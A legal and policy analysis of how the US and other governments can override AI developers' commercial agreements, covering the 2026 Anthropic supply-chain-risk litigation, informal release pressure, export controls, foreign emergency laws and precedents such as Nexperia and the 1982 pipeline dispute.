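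The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same one, and found them sufficient. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. The ruling was not very surprising, since Katsas and Rao had questioned at the May hearing whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

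Lin handles the evidence more convincingly. Hidden behaviour in a model is a real technical risk, but the government did not explain why the risk was greater with Anthropic than with the suppliers it kept. The majority's position is stronger on who should decide. If the Pentagon wrongly trusts a supplier in wartime, soldiers may die, and judges are poorly placed to estimate that risk.

Anthropic's defence also relied heavily on its lack of access to the deployed model. A developer that runs its own filters on a hosted model, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, would find it harder to argue that it couldn't interfere during an operation.

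### Whether a contract term can be a supply-chain risk

In his memorandum, Michael called Anthropic's limits on use an "operational veto" and argued that this alone met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin disagreed because she read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly for years. She reasoned that if insisting on a contract term made a supplier a potential adversary, the statute would barely limit the secretary.

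The D.C. Circuit was interpreting section 4713, whose definition does not include the word "adversary". Frazier, a legal commentator, notes that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. Anthropic complains that the majority's rule gives the secretary power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

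The difference in wording gives the majority a reasonable starting point, because "any person" clearly covers an American company and manipulation can be open. But the definition's other examples include sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. A company that says beforehand that it won't sell a product for a certain use is not manipulating the product in the ordinary sense of the word.

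The ruling could affect many other suppliers, because software licences routinely restrict use. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech, including by taking away business. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech had caused the harm.

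The D.C. majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas therefore saw the conflict as a contractual dispute. He gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, such as "sanctimonious rhetoric", because most of the post was about access to the models.

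Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The limits on use had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Officials mentioned supply-chain risk only after the argument became public. The memorandum included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government announced the punishment on social media before preparing any findings.

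The timing alone can't settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and publicised its refusal in the same statement on 26 February. The scale of the response is better evidence. A breakdown in negotiations explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. Lin was reviewing those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which fits the contractual explanation much better.

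The legal tests also differed slightly. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin held that the government had not proved this, partly because it had argued in court that the risk would remain whatever contract terms it obtained. In her view, this meant that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by giving in.

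### Notice and a chance to reply

Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before a serious penalty, as in *Ralls* (Section 4). Lin found that Anthropic had received neither, and that this mattered because Michael's main fear was based on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected. Besides *Ralls*, Lin relied on *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself held that the Pentagon should have notified a Chinese sensor maker before listing it as a Chinese military company.

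In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit found no violation of the Constitution or of section 4713. Hegseth made his decision on 3 March and told the company on 4 March. Only the urgent procedure allows him to tell a company after he has decided. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that he skipped the notice Congress required.

The government's conduct is good evidence that there was no real urgency. It planned to go on using Claude for six months, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. The Pentagon could reply that removing software safely from systems in use during a war takes time, and that it urgently needed to stop contractors from building Claude into new ones.

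Winning on notice alone might not have helped Anthropic much. In *Hesai* the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the listing in force. Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation because she found it wrong in substance as well as procedure.

### Why the same facts led to different results

The judges' own views may explain part of the split. President Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

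The differences between the two laws and between the government's actions in each case explain more of why the rulings differed. Lin applied a narrower definition of risk and reviewed a set of sweeping orders and a ban on commercial dealings that the government conceded had no basis in any statute. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition and reviewed a single, more conventional exclusion. A future secretary who wanted to exclude a developer would probably learn from these cases to use section 4713, write a longer memorandum and avoid posting about the decision on social media.

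The split may not last, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with other decisions, including Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for his forecast, since full-court rehearings are rare.

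The government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against her August judgment, which it normally had 60 days to do.

### How long it took, and what it cost

Anthropic got its first relief 27 days after the posts, and only for part of its exclusion.

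| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the posts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President's and Hegseth's posts | 0 |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice | 5 |
| 9 March | Both lawsuits filed | 10 |
| 26 March | California court grants preliminary injunction | 27 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the exclusion | 40 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 81 |
| 27 August | California judgment for Anthropic | 181 |
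| 25 September | D.C. Circuit judgment for the government | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for rehearing | 228 |

This is fast for complex litigation. Anthropic had money, experienced lawyers and supporting briefs from former judges, retired military officers and employees of its competitors, and the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case. Even so, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell in early September, about three weeks before the court's judgment.

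In the first month, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

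Those larger losses were forecasts, and the injunction probably prevented most of them. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. But the section 4713 exclusion was in force throughout that period, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive losing Pentagon work alone. The D.C. Circuit's description of the financial risk as "relatively contained" was fair for the exclusion it was reviewing, but it would have badly understated the risk from Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

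Anthropic did not seek damages in either case, so even a complete victory would not have repaid the sales it lost.

### What the partners could expect from a lawsuit

Suppose the Pentagon uses section 4713 to exclude the developer in the access agreement. The three partners would keep their accelerators and models, because the law covers only US government procurement. Their main worry is a wider ban like the one Hegseth posted. The cluster may depend on a cloud company or chip supplier that also sells to the US military, and that company might stop work for a few weeks while its lawyers decide whether the ban is valid. An allied government that trains with the United States or buys weapons with it might even wonder whether it counts as a "partner" of the military.

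The agreement's weapons ban and joint board could also make exclusion more likely. If the Pentagon saw an "operational veto" in Anthropic's limits on use, it could easily see one in a foreign vote on whether it gets the next model. Section 4713 does not allow exclusion based solely on foreign ownership, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* points out, but the partners' veto comes from a contract rather than ownership, so that limit might not protect the developer. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping the US government's versions of its models outside the joint board's authority.

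The partners pay about $1.6 million a day for their service, so litigation would become more urgent if a different order, such as an export control, cut it off. At the pace of the California case, they would lose about $44 million worth of service before any relief. If their case went like the one in D.C., they would lose about $345 million worth before the court ruled for the government. The June export order lasted only 18 days, so it would have ended before a judge acted at either pace.

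The developer would also have fewer arguments than Anthropic had, because it generally could not ask a judge to set aside an export control as arbitrary (Section 3). It could still claim retaliation, but it would need evidence as unusual as the February posts, which a careful government would not provide.

The partners could not easily bring these claims themselves, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2002, in a case against Libya, that foreign states have no due process rights. The partners would have to rely on the developer to bring them, and the developer might prefer to settle with its own government.

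The contract should therefore require the developer to seek emergency relief within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, if an order stops it from serving the partners and it has a reasonable legal argument. Anthropic sued ten days after the posts, without having seen the Pentagon's full reasons. The developer could file faster if it prepared its technical evidence in advance, including a sworn description of what it can and cannot do to a model after delivery. The partners should also ask for copies of any order they can lawfully see, so they can file a supporting brief in time for the first hearing.

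## Checking for pressure without a formal order

A developer that expects to lose in court, or to win too late, has good reason to do what the government wants before it issues a formal order. No one then has an order to challenge, and the foreign partners in the access agreement may never learn why their service changed. The override powers still matter in these cases because they determine what might happen to a developer that refuses.

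### Why a developer gives in

Suppose an official asks the developer to keep a new model from the three partners for 30 days. No law requires the developer to agree, so it has to decide whether refusing is worth the risk.

It would first estimate what fighting the government would cost the developer. In June, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the export order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and ended up cutting off every customer. If a similar shutdown cost this developer $20 million a day, it would lose $360 million in 18 days.

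Even a developer with a strong legal case loses the $360 million if the shutdown ends before a judge acts, so its decision depends mostly on how likely the government is to issue an order at all. If the developer had to refund thirty days of the partners' fees in full, about $49 million, refusing would make financial sense only if the developer thought the chance of a shutdown was below about 14%. If the contract excuses the delay and the partners keep paying, agreeing costs the developer almost nothing, and even a 1% risk of a shutdown might persuade it to agree.

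The government's goodwill is also valuable. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). That week he introduced G20 ministers to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped repair the relationship. But one department's goodwill doesn't bind another. The Pentagon kept defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court and won about three weeks later.

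Finally, the developer would check what its rivals have agreed to. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 (Tech Newsday, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*). A company that refuses alone looks uncooperative, and its competitors can take its customers if the government shuts it down. Hegseth's February threat to use the Defense Production Act was also more credible because other companies had already accepted his terms.

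OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how such pressure can work. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later model. The timing fits his account, although OpenAI may also have thought the government's security concerns were reasonable.

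### What Anthropic undertook in June

Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly eased the export order, already recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter of 30 June, which withdrew the order, listed three undertakings:

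- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic gave more detail in its own statement that day, describing its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
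- It would quickly report significant ways around its safeguards and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation".
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Neither list includes a promise to wait for government approval before releasing a model. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The same department would decide whether Anthropic had breached a commitment and punish the breach, so Anthropic has a strong reason to do more than it promised.

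Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after the order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export it, but said it was still in talks with the government about expanding access beyond the approved US organisations to other domestic and international partners. Foreign organisations were therefore still waiting on those talks. Anthropic may have wanted to be cautious anyway, but an outsider couldn't tell how much of the delay was its own choice.

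The settlement also changed Fable 5 for ordinary customers. When the stricter filter blocked a request, even a harmless one, Anthropic sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A less open company could make the same change without telling its users.

### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the export order. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

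A foreign customer could therefore get the model third, after the US government and the trusted partners it helped to select. The 30-day limit covers only the government's head start. The order doesn't limit how long everyone else waits after the trusted partners get the model, so the total delay could exceed 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This assurance is narrow because another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so Commerce could still use export controls ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that completes the review has no guarantee that the government will leave its model alone.

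### The framework that officials have not published

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by their 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, but the executive order does not classify the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

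The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release, so a request for delay may come after a developer has promised customers a release date.

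The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to make the government disclose the framework, its list of participants and the legal authority behind it, according to the group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

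Conner's question about other governments matters most to the partners, and it has no public answer. Axios' sources could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentions a disputed claim that Anthropic provoked the June order by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The government attributed the order to the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. But if the disputed claim is even partly true, a cautious developer would ask Washington before giving an ally early access, whether or not the framework requires it.

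The administration has since added a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September, and it covers independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). None of these goals settles what companies may share with foreign governments. The auditors' reports could still be useful to the partners if the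 developer shared them.

### Chip licences for a share of revenue

The government can also bargain informally for money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December 2025, he said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The following month, the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips, which would pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

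The 15% deal looks legally weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the port. A share of revenue also has little to do with the cost of processing a licence. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but they legally needed its permission to sell the chips.

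The tariff is easier to defend, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports and the administration based it on a different law from the one it used for the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. A court might still ask whether it is really a charge on exports, because these chips are imported only to be re-exported.

A court may never decide either question. The companies wanted the sales, so they had little reason to sue, and almost anyone else would struggle to show a direct injury. A legally doubtful deal like this can therefore last as long as both sides find it useful. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation implementing the 15% arrangement.

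### Whether a request is better than an order

The GPT-5.6 episode is a good argument for informal dealing. OpenAI's limited release lasted 12 days, and no customer lost a model it was already using. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and cut off everyone's access to two models. Officials can also adjust an informal arrangement as evidence comes in, for example by approving a few more organisations each day. If they learn of a specific danger just before a release, an informal request may well do less harm than a formal order.

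The main disadvantage is that a request may leave no record. Courts can sometimes review informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against companies to punish or suppress someone else's speech. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* that same year, it held that social media users lacked standing because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them. A customer who lost access to an AI model would have the same difficulty.

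Formal orders can be nearly as opaque as informal pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that the June order had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). Even so, Bloomberg had a letter to publish, and a customer had an order to challenge.

Private arrangements also make unequal treatment easy. Companies outside the August meeting did not know the rules, and Conner points out that the government could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other. He offers no evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Even OpenAI, which received approval in under two weeks, said the reviews were not sustainable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the whole approach "volatile".

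Informal dealing therefore seems reasonable for a short pause over a specific danger, but much less reasonable as the permanent way to control releases. Keeping the terms secret is especially hard to justify. Anthropic published a list of its commitments in June, so the government could presumably publish at least a summary of its framework.

### Signs of a quiet change

The partners in the access agreement can look for several signs that the developer has changed its promises under pressure.

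| Sign | What the partners might see |
|---|---|
| Staggered release | US organisations get a new model weeks earlier, and the developer gives only a vague reason |
| Weaker product under the same name | The model refuses more routine requests, or an older model answers them |
| Less capacity | The contract still promises 30,000 accelerators, but responses slow down after the developer offers computing power to the government |
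| Softer wording | The developer proposes limiting the weapons ban to uses that are already unlawful |
| Less information | The joint board gets a summary in place of the full test results |
| New charge | The developer adds a "compliance" fee; a 15% share of the partners' payments would be $90 million a year |

The partners could detect some of these changes by sending the model the same 1,000 routine requests every week and recording refusals, response times and which model answered. A rise from 20 refusals to 60 would be unlikely to be due to chance. They should also compare their results with a US customer's, because a change that affects only foreign customers is much more suspicious.

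A single delayed release or adjusted filter is weak evidence of government pressure, since developers also make these changes for their own reasons. Anthropic's pause in November, for example, was its own decision. Several changes soon after a dispute with the US government would be better evidence.

The contract can make government pressure easier to detect. Spencer Fane advises customers to have suppliers confirm that their models face no pending or threatened export action, and promise to notify them promptly if that changes. The partners should extend this to informal requests, because a developer can usually disclose those unless it has agreed to keep them confidential. A senior officer could also sign a monthly statement that the developer has not changed access, capacity or limits on use at a government's request. If the officer stopped signing, the partners would know to ask questions,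 even if the developer could not explain why.

They should also make voluntary delays expensive for the developer. If it had to refund the full fees for each day it withheld a model without a legal order, a 30-day delay would cost it about $49 million. The developer might still agree to the government's request, but it would have a reason to ask for a shorter delay or insist on a written order.

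## Checking other governments' powers, and what happens when two states give opposite orders

Even if the US government leaves the access agreement alone, another government might interfere with it. To do so, that government needs a connection to the agreement that puts some person or property within its power. The partners can identify the relevant states by checking for six kinds of connection.

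Suppose one of the three partners is the Netherlands. The developer sets up a Dutch subsidiary and gives it a copy of the models' weights, which the subsidiary runs on 3,000 accelerators in Rotterdam as a backup for all three partners.

| Hold | What a state can do with it | States with this hold on the Rotterdam copy |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Give orders to the company and its directors, or take control of its shares | Netherlands |
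| Parent company | Order the parent to control what its subsidiary does | United States |
| Data centre | Seize equipment, or stop anyone from moving it | Netherlands |
| Origin of chips and technology | Require a licence for delivery, resale or repair | United States, and Taiwan if a factory there made the chips |
| Staff nationality | Forbid its citizens to work on the system | Each engineer's country |
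| Customers | Forbid local use, or threaten the supplier's other sales there | All three partners' countries, and any other large market |

These forms of leverage vary in strength. Dutch officials can enter the data centre, while the US government must act through the parent company or withhold things the copy will need later. But threatening the parent may be enough, since the developer has far more to lose in the United States than in Rotterdam.

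### How US rules follow a product abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made in other countries. The item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a destination, company or use that the rule covers.

An accelerator from a Taiwanese factory may never enter the United States, but the manufacturer almost certainly used American design software or chipmaking equipment. The first condition is therefore easy to meet, so the rule's reach depends mainly on the second. BIS has used the rule mainly against Russia, Chinese buyers of advanced chips, and particular companies such as Huawei.

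Allied governments are mostly outside the rule for now, but BIS could extend it to them quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government stopped enforcing in 2025, applied the same approach to some model weights that companies trained abroad on advanced chips. If BIS revived that approach, a partner could train its own model at home and still need American permission to share it.

### Override laws outside the United States

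Other governments have their own powers to override private agreements. Some can be used as quickly as an "is informed" letter, and the powers differ a good deal on whether the state has to pay.

| Law | Who decides | How fast | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A senior minister | Up to 30 working days to screen a deal and 75 to assess it, or longer by agreement; interim orders can freeze it meanwhile | No right to it, but ministers may give financial help |
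| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if urgent | At once, but regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them | Regulations can allow requisition with or without it |
| EU Chips Act and internal-market emergency law | Member governments declare the crisis, then the European Commission acts | No fixed time, but the vote comes first | A fair price for the goods |
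| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Any minister, with the economic affairs minister's agreement | The same day | Yes, for damage the order causes |
| Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act | The minister for the sector | 30 days, extendable to four months | For secret patents, but not for blocked infrastructure plans |
| China's Export Control Law | The commerce ministry and other state bodies | The same day | No general right |
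| China's National Defence Mobilisation Law | The legislature's standing committee, or the cabinet and military commission if urgent | At once in an emergency | Yes, for requisitioned property |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Cabinet departments | The same day | None from the state |

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, ministers can block or unwind a deal that gives someone control over a company or an asset. Assets include information with economic value, so the Act could cover a licence to use model weights. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company. That year they also ordered the chipmaker Nexperia to sell Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in Wales, as Newswav's *Netherlands invokes rare emergency law to take charge of Chinese chipmaker* recounts. The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers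 much wider powers, including requisitioning property, but only in a serious emergency, and they didn't use them even during the coronavirus pandemic.

The EU Chips Act of 2023 contains the closest European equivalent to a rated order. In a chip crisis, the Commission can require certain factories, mainly ones with special status or public funding under the Act, to put an order for a critical sector ahead of their other contracts. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, extends priority requests to other goods, but a company can decline if it gives reasons. Neither law seems to let the Commission take over rented computing power. They are more likely to affect the Rotterdam copy by delaying its replacement chips.

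The Dutch Goods Availability Act dates from 1952 but could plausibly cover AI model weights, because its original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), applies to intangible as well as physical goods. A minister can forbid whoever holds the goods to move or alter them, or order changes to how they use them, and the order also binds later holders. The minister might therefore order the Rotterdam subsidiary to serve Dutch hospitals before the other two partners. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found no further criteria in the Act for using these powers, which leaves ministers a lot of discretion.

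Japan's Act, passed in 2022, relies more on subsidies and screening than on compulsion. Operators of designated infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, must notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance. If a Japanese power company wanted to build the developer's models into its control systems, a minister could order it to change or drop the plan. The Act also lets the government keep sensitive patent applications secret.

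China has the broadest collection of powers. Its commerce ministry can stop exports to named companies, and in September 2025 it barred exports of dual-use goods to three American entities (MOFCOM, 2025). The mobilisation law lets the authorities requisition civilian property when national security is under threat. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets officials freeze the property of people behind sanctions on China and forbids companies in China to help enforce those sanctions. A Chinese business that is harmed when another company complies with foreign sanctions can sue that company. A developer with Chinese suppliers or sales could therefore face a claim in China for complying with US sanctions.

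### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that European firms were building. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under US licences (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Such licences had long included a clause binding the foreign buyer to US rules on resale (Congressional Research Service, October 1982). Some European manufacturers had therefore first become subject to US rules by signing a contract.

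European governments wanted the gas and had supported the deals. The French prime minister's office said it could not "accept unilateral actions taken by the US", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France defies US embargo on Soviet pipeline* (1982). In formal comments on 12 August, the European Community (1982) argued that Siberian gas would supply less than 4% of its energy and would not make it dangerously dependent.

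Washington told Dresser France not to deliver compressors that were ready to ship, because the company's ultimate parent was in Dallas. In August the French government ordered it to deliver them. The company asked an American court for protection, but Judge Thomas Flannery cleared the way for penalties, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported. Dresser France obeyed the French order. The US Commerce Department then cut off American exports to Dresser France and to Creusot-Loire, a main French contractor. The department later narrowed the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas equipment and technology.

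A similar conflict reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver because of the US embargo, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. The court in The Hague decided the case, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, on 17 September 1982. The main question was whether international law let the United States impose its embargo on a company outside its territory. The court considered several possible justifications, including Sensor's American ownership and the embargo's connection to US security, but found that none applied and ordered Sensor to deliver.

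Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November, about five months after extending them. France and the Dutch court had prevailed on the immediate deliveries because the companies were on their territory. But France couldn't make American suppliers keep selling to Dresser France, so the company still lost access to things it needed when it obeyed the French order.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey specified foreign rules. Britain used one in 1982 to order several companies to ignore the pipeline embargo. The EU adopted its own in 1996. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains that the EU expanded that statute after President Trump restored sanctions on Iran.

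The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this law in 2021, in a case between Iran's Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland, which had ended the bank's phone and internet contracts. The court held that a company must not end a contract to comply with a listed US law unless the Commission permits it, even if no American official has told the company to act. But national judges must consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses.

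The European law would not currently help the partners much. Its list covers particular US sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran, not export controls in general, so it would not cover an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The EU could expand the list, but a developer with most of its business in the United States might still obey the US government and accept a European penalty.

### Nexperia and the missing car chips

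Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. According to DW, Nexperia makes components in Europe, sends them to China for finishing and ships them back to European customers. The Netherlands and China could therefore each halt a different stage of production.

The United States had also put Wingtech on a list of restricted companies in December 2024, and on 30 September 2025 it published a rule extending those restrictions to Nexperia and other businesses at least half owned by listed companies. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) recounts that Dutch economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act that day. His stated reason was that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been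 improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. It was the first use of the Act since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

For up to a year, the order barred Nexperia from moving operations or dismissing executives without approval. Karremans could also block or reverse company decisions. Nexperia could challenge the order in court, but a challenge would not suspend it. On the day of the order, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs appointed officials to supervise compliance (*Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025).

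On 1 October, Nexperia's other board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang that day and put the Chinese owner's shares under an administrator, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). It acted under ordinary Dutch company law, and its measures have lasted much longer than the minister's.

China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain components, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025). The Dutch minister had acted to keep chips available to Europe, but he had no power over the Chinese plants that finished them.

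Car makers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at its Mexican plant on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. Its global production in November fell 33.7% from a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers’ Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025). Honda estimated that chip shortages would reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles, according to SemiMedia. Nissan planned to make about 900 fewer vehicles at one Japanese plant, but Toyota was unaffected (Chiang and Hsiao, *Nexperia chip disruption forces Honda and Nissan to cut production*).

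Global Trade Alert dates the end of the export ban to 31 October. DW cited a Wall Street Journal report that China had agreed to exempt Nexperia chips after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. On 9 November Beijing confirmed exemptions for civilian uses, according to Reuters' *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, the day Honda's Mexican plant restarted. The Chinese ban had lasted about four weeks and the Dutch order about seven.

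But the company did not recover when the governments backed down. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the business that had "severely disrupted" production. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) reported that by August the Chinese side was speeding up its separation from the European factories.

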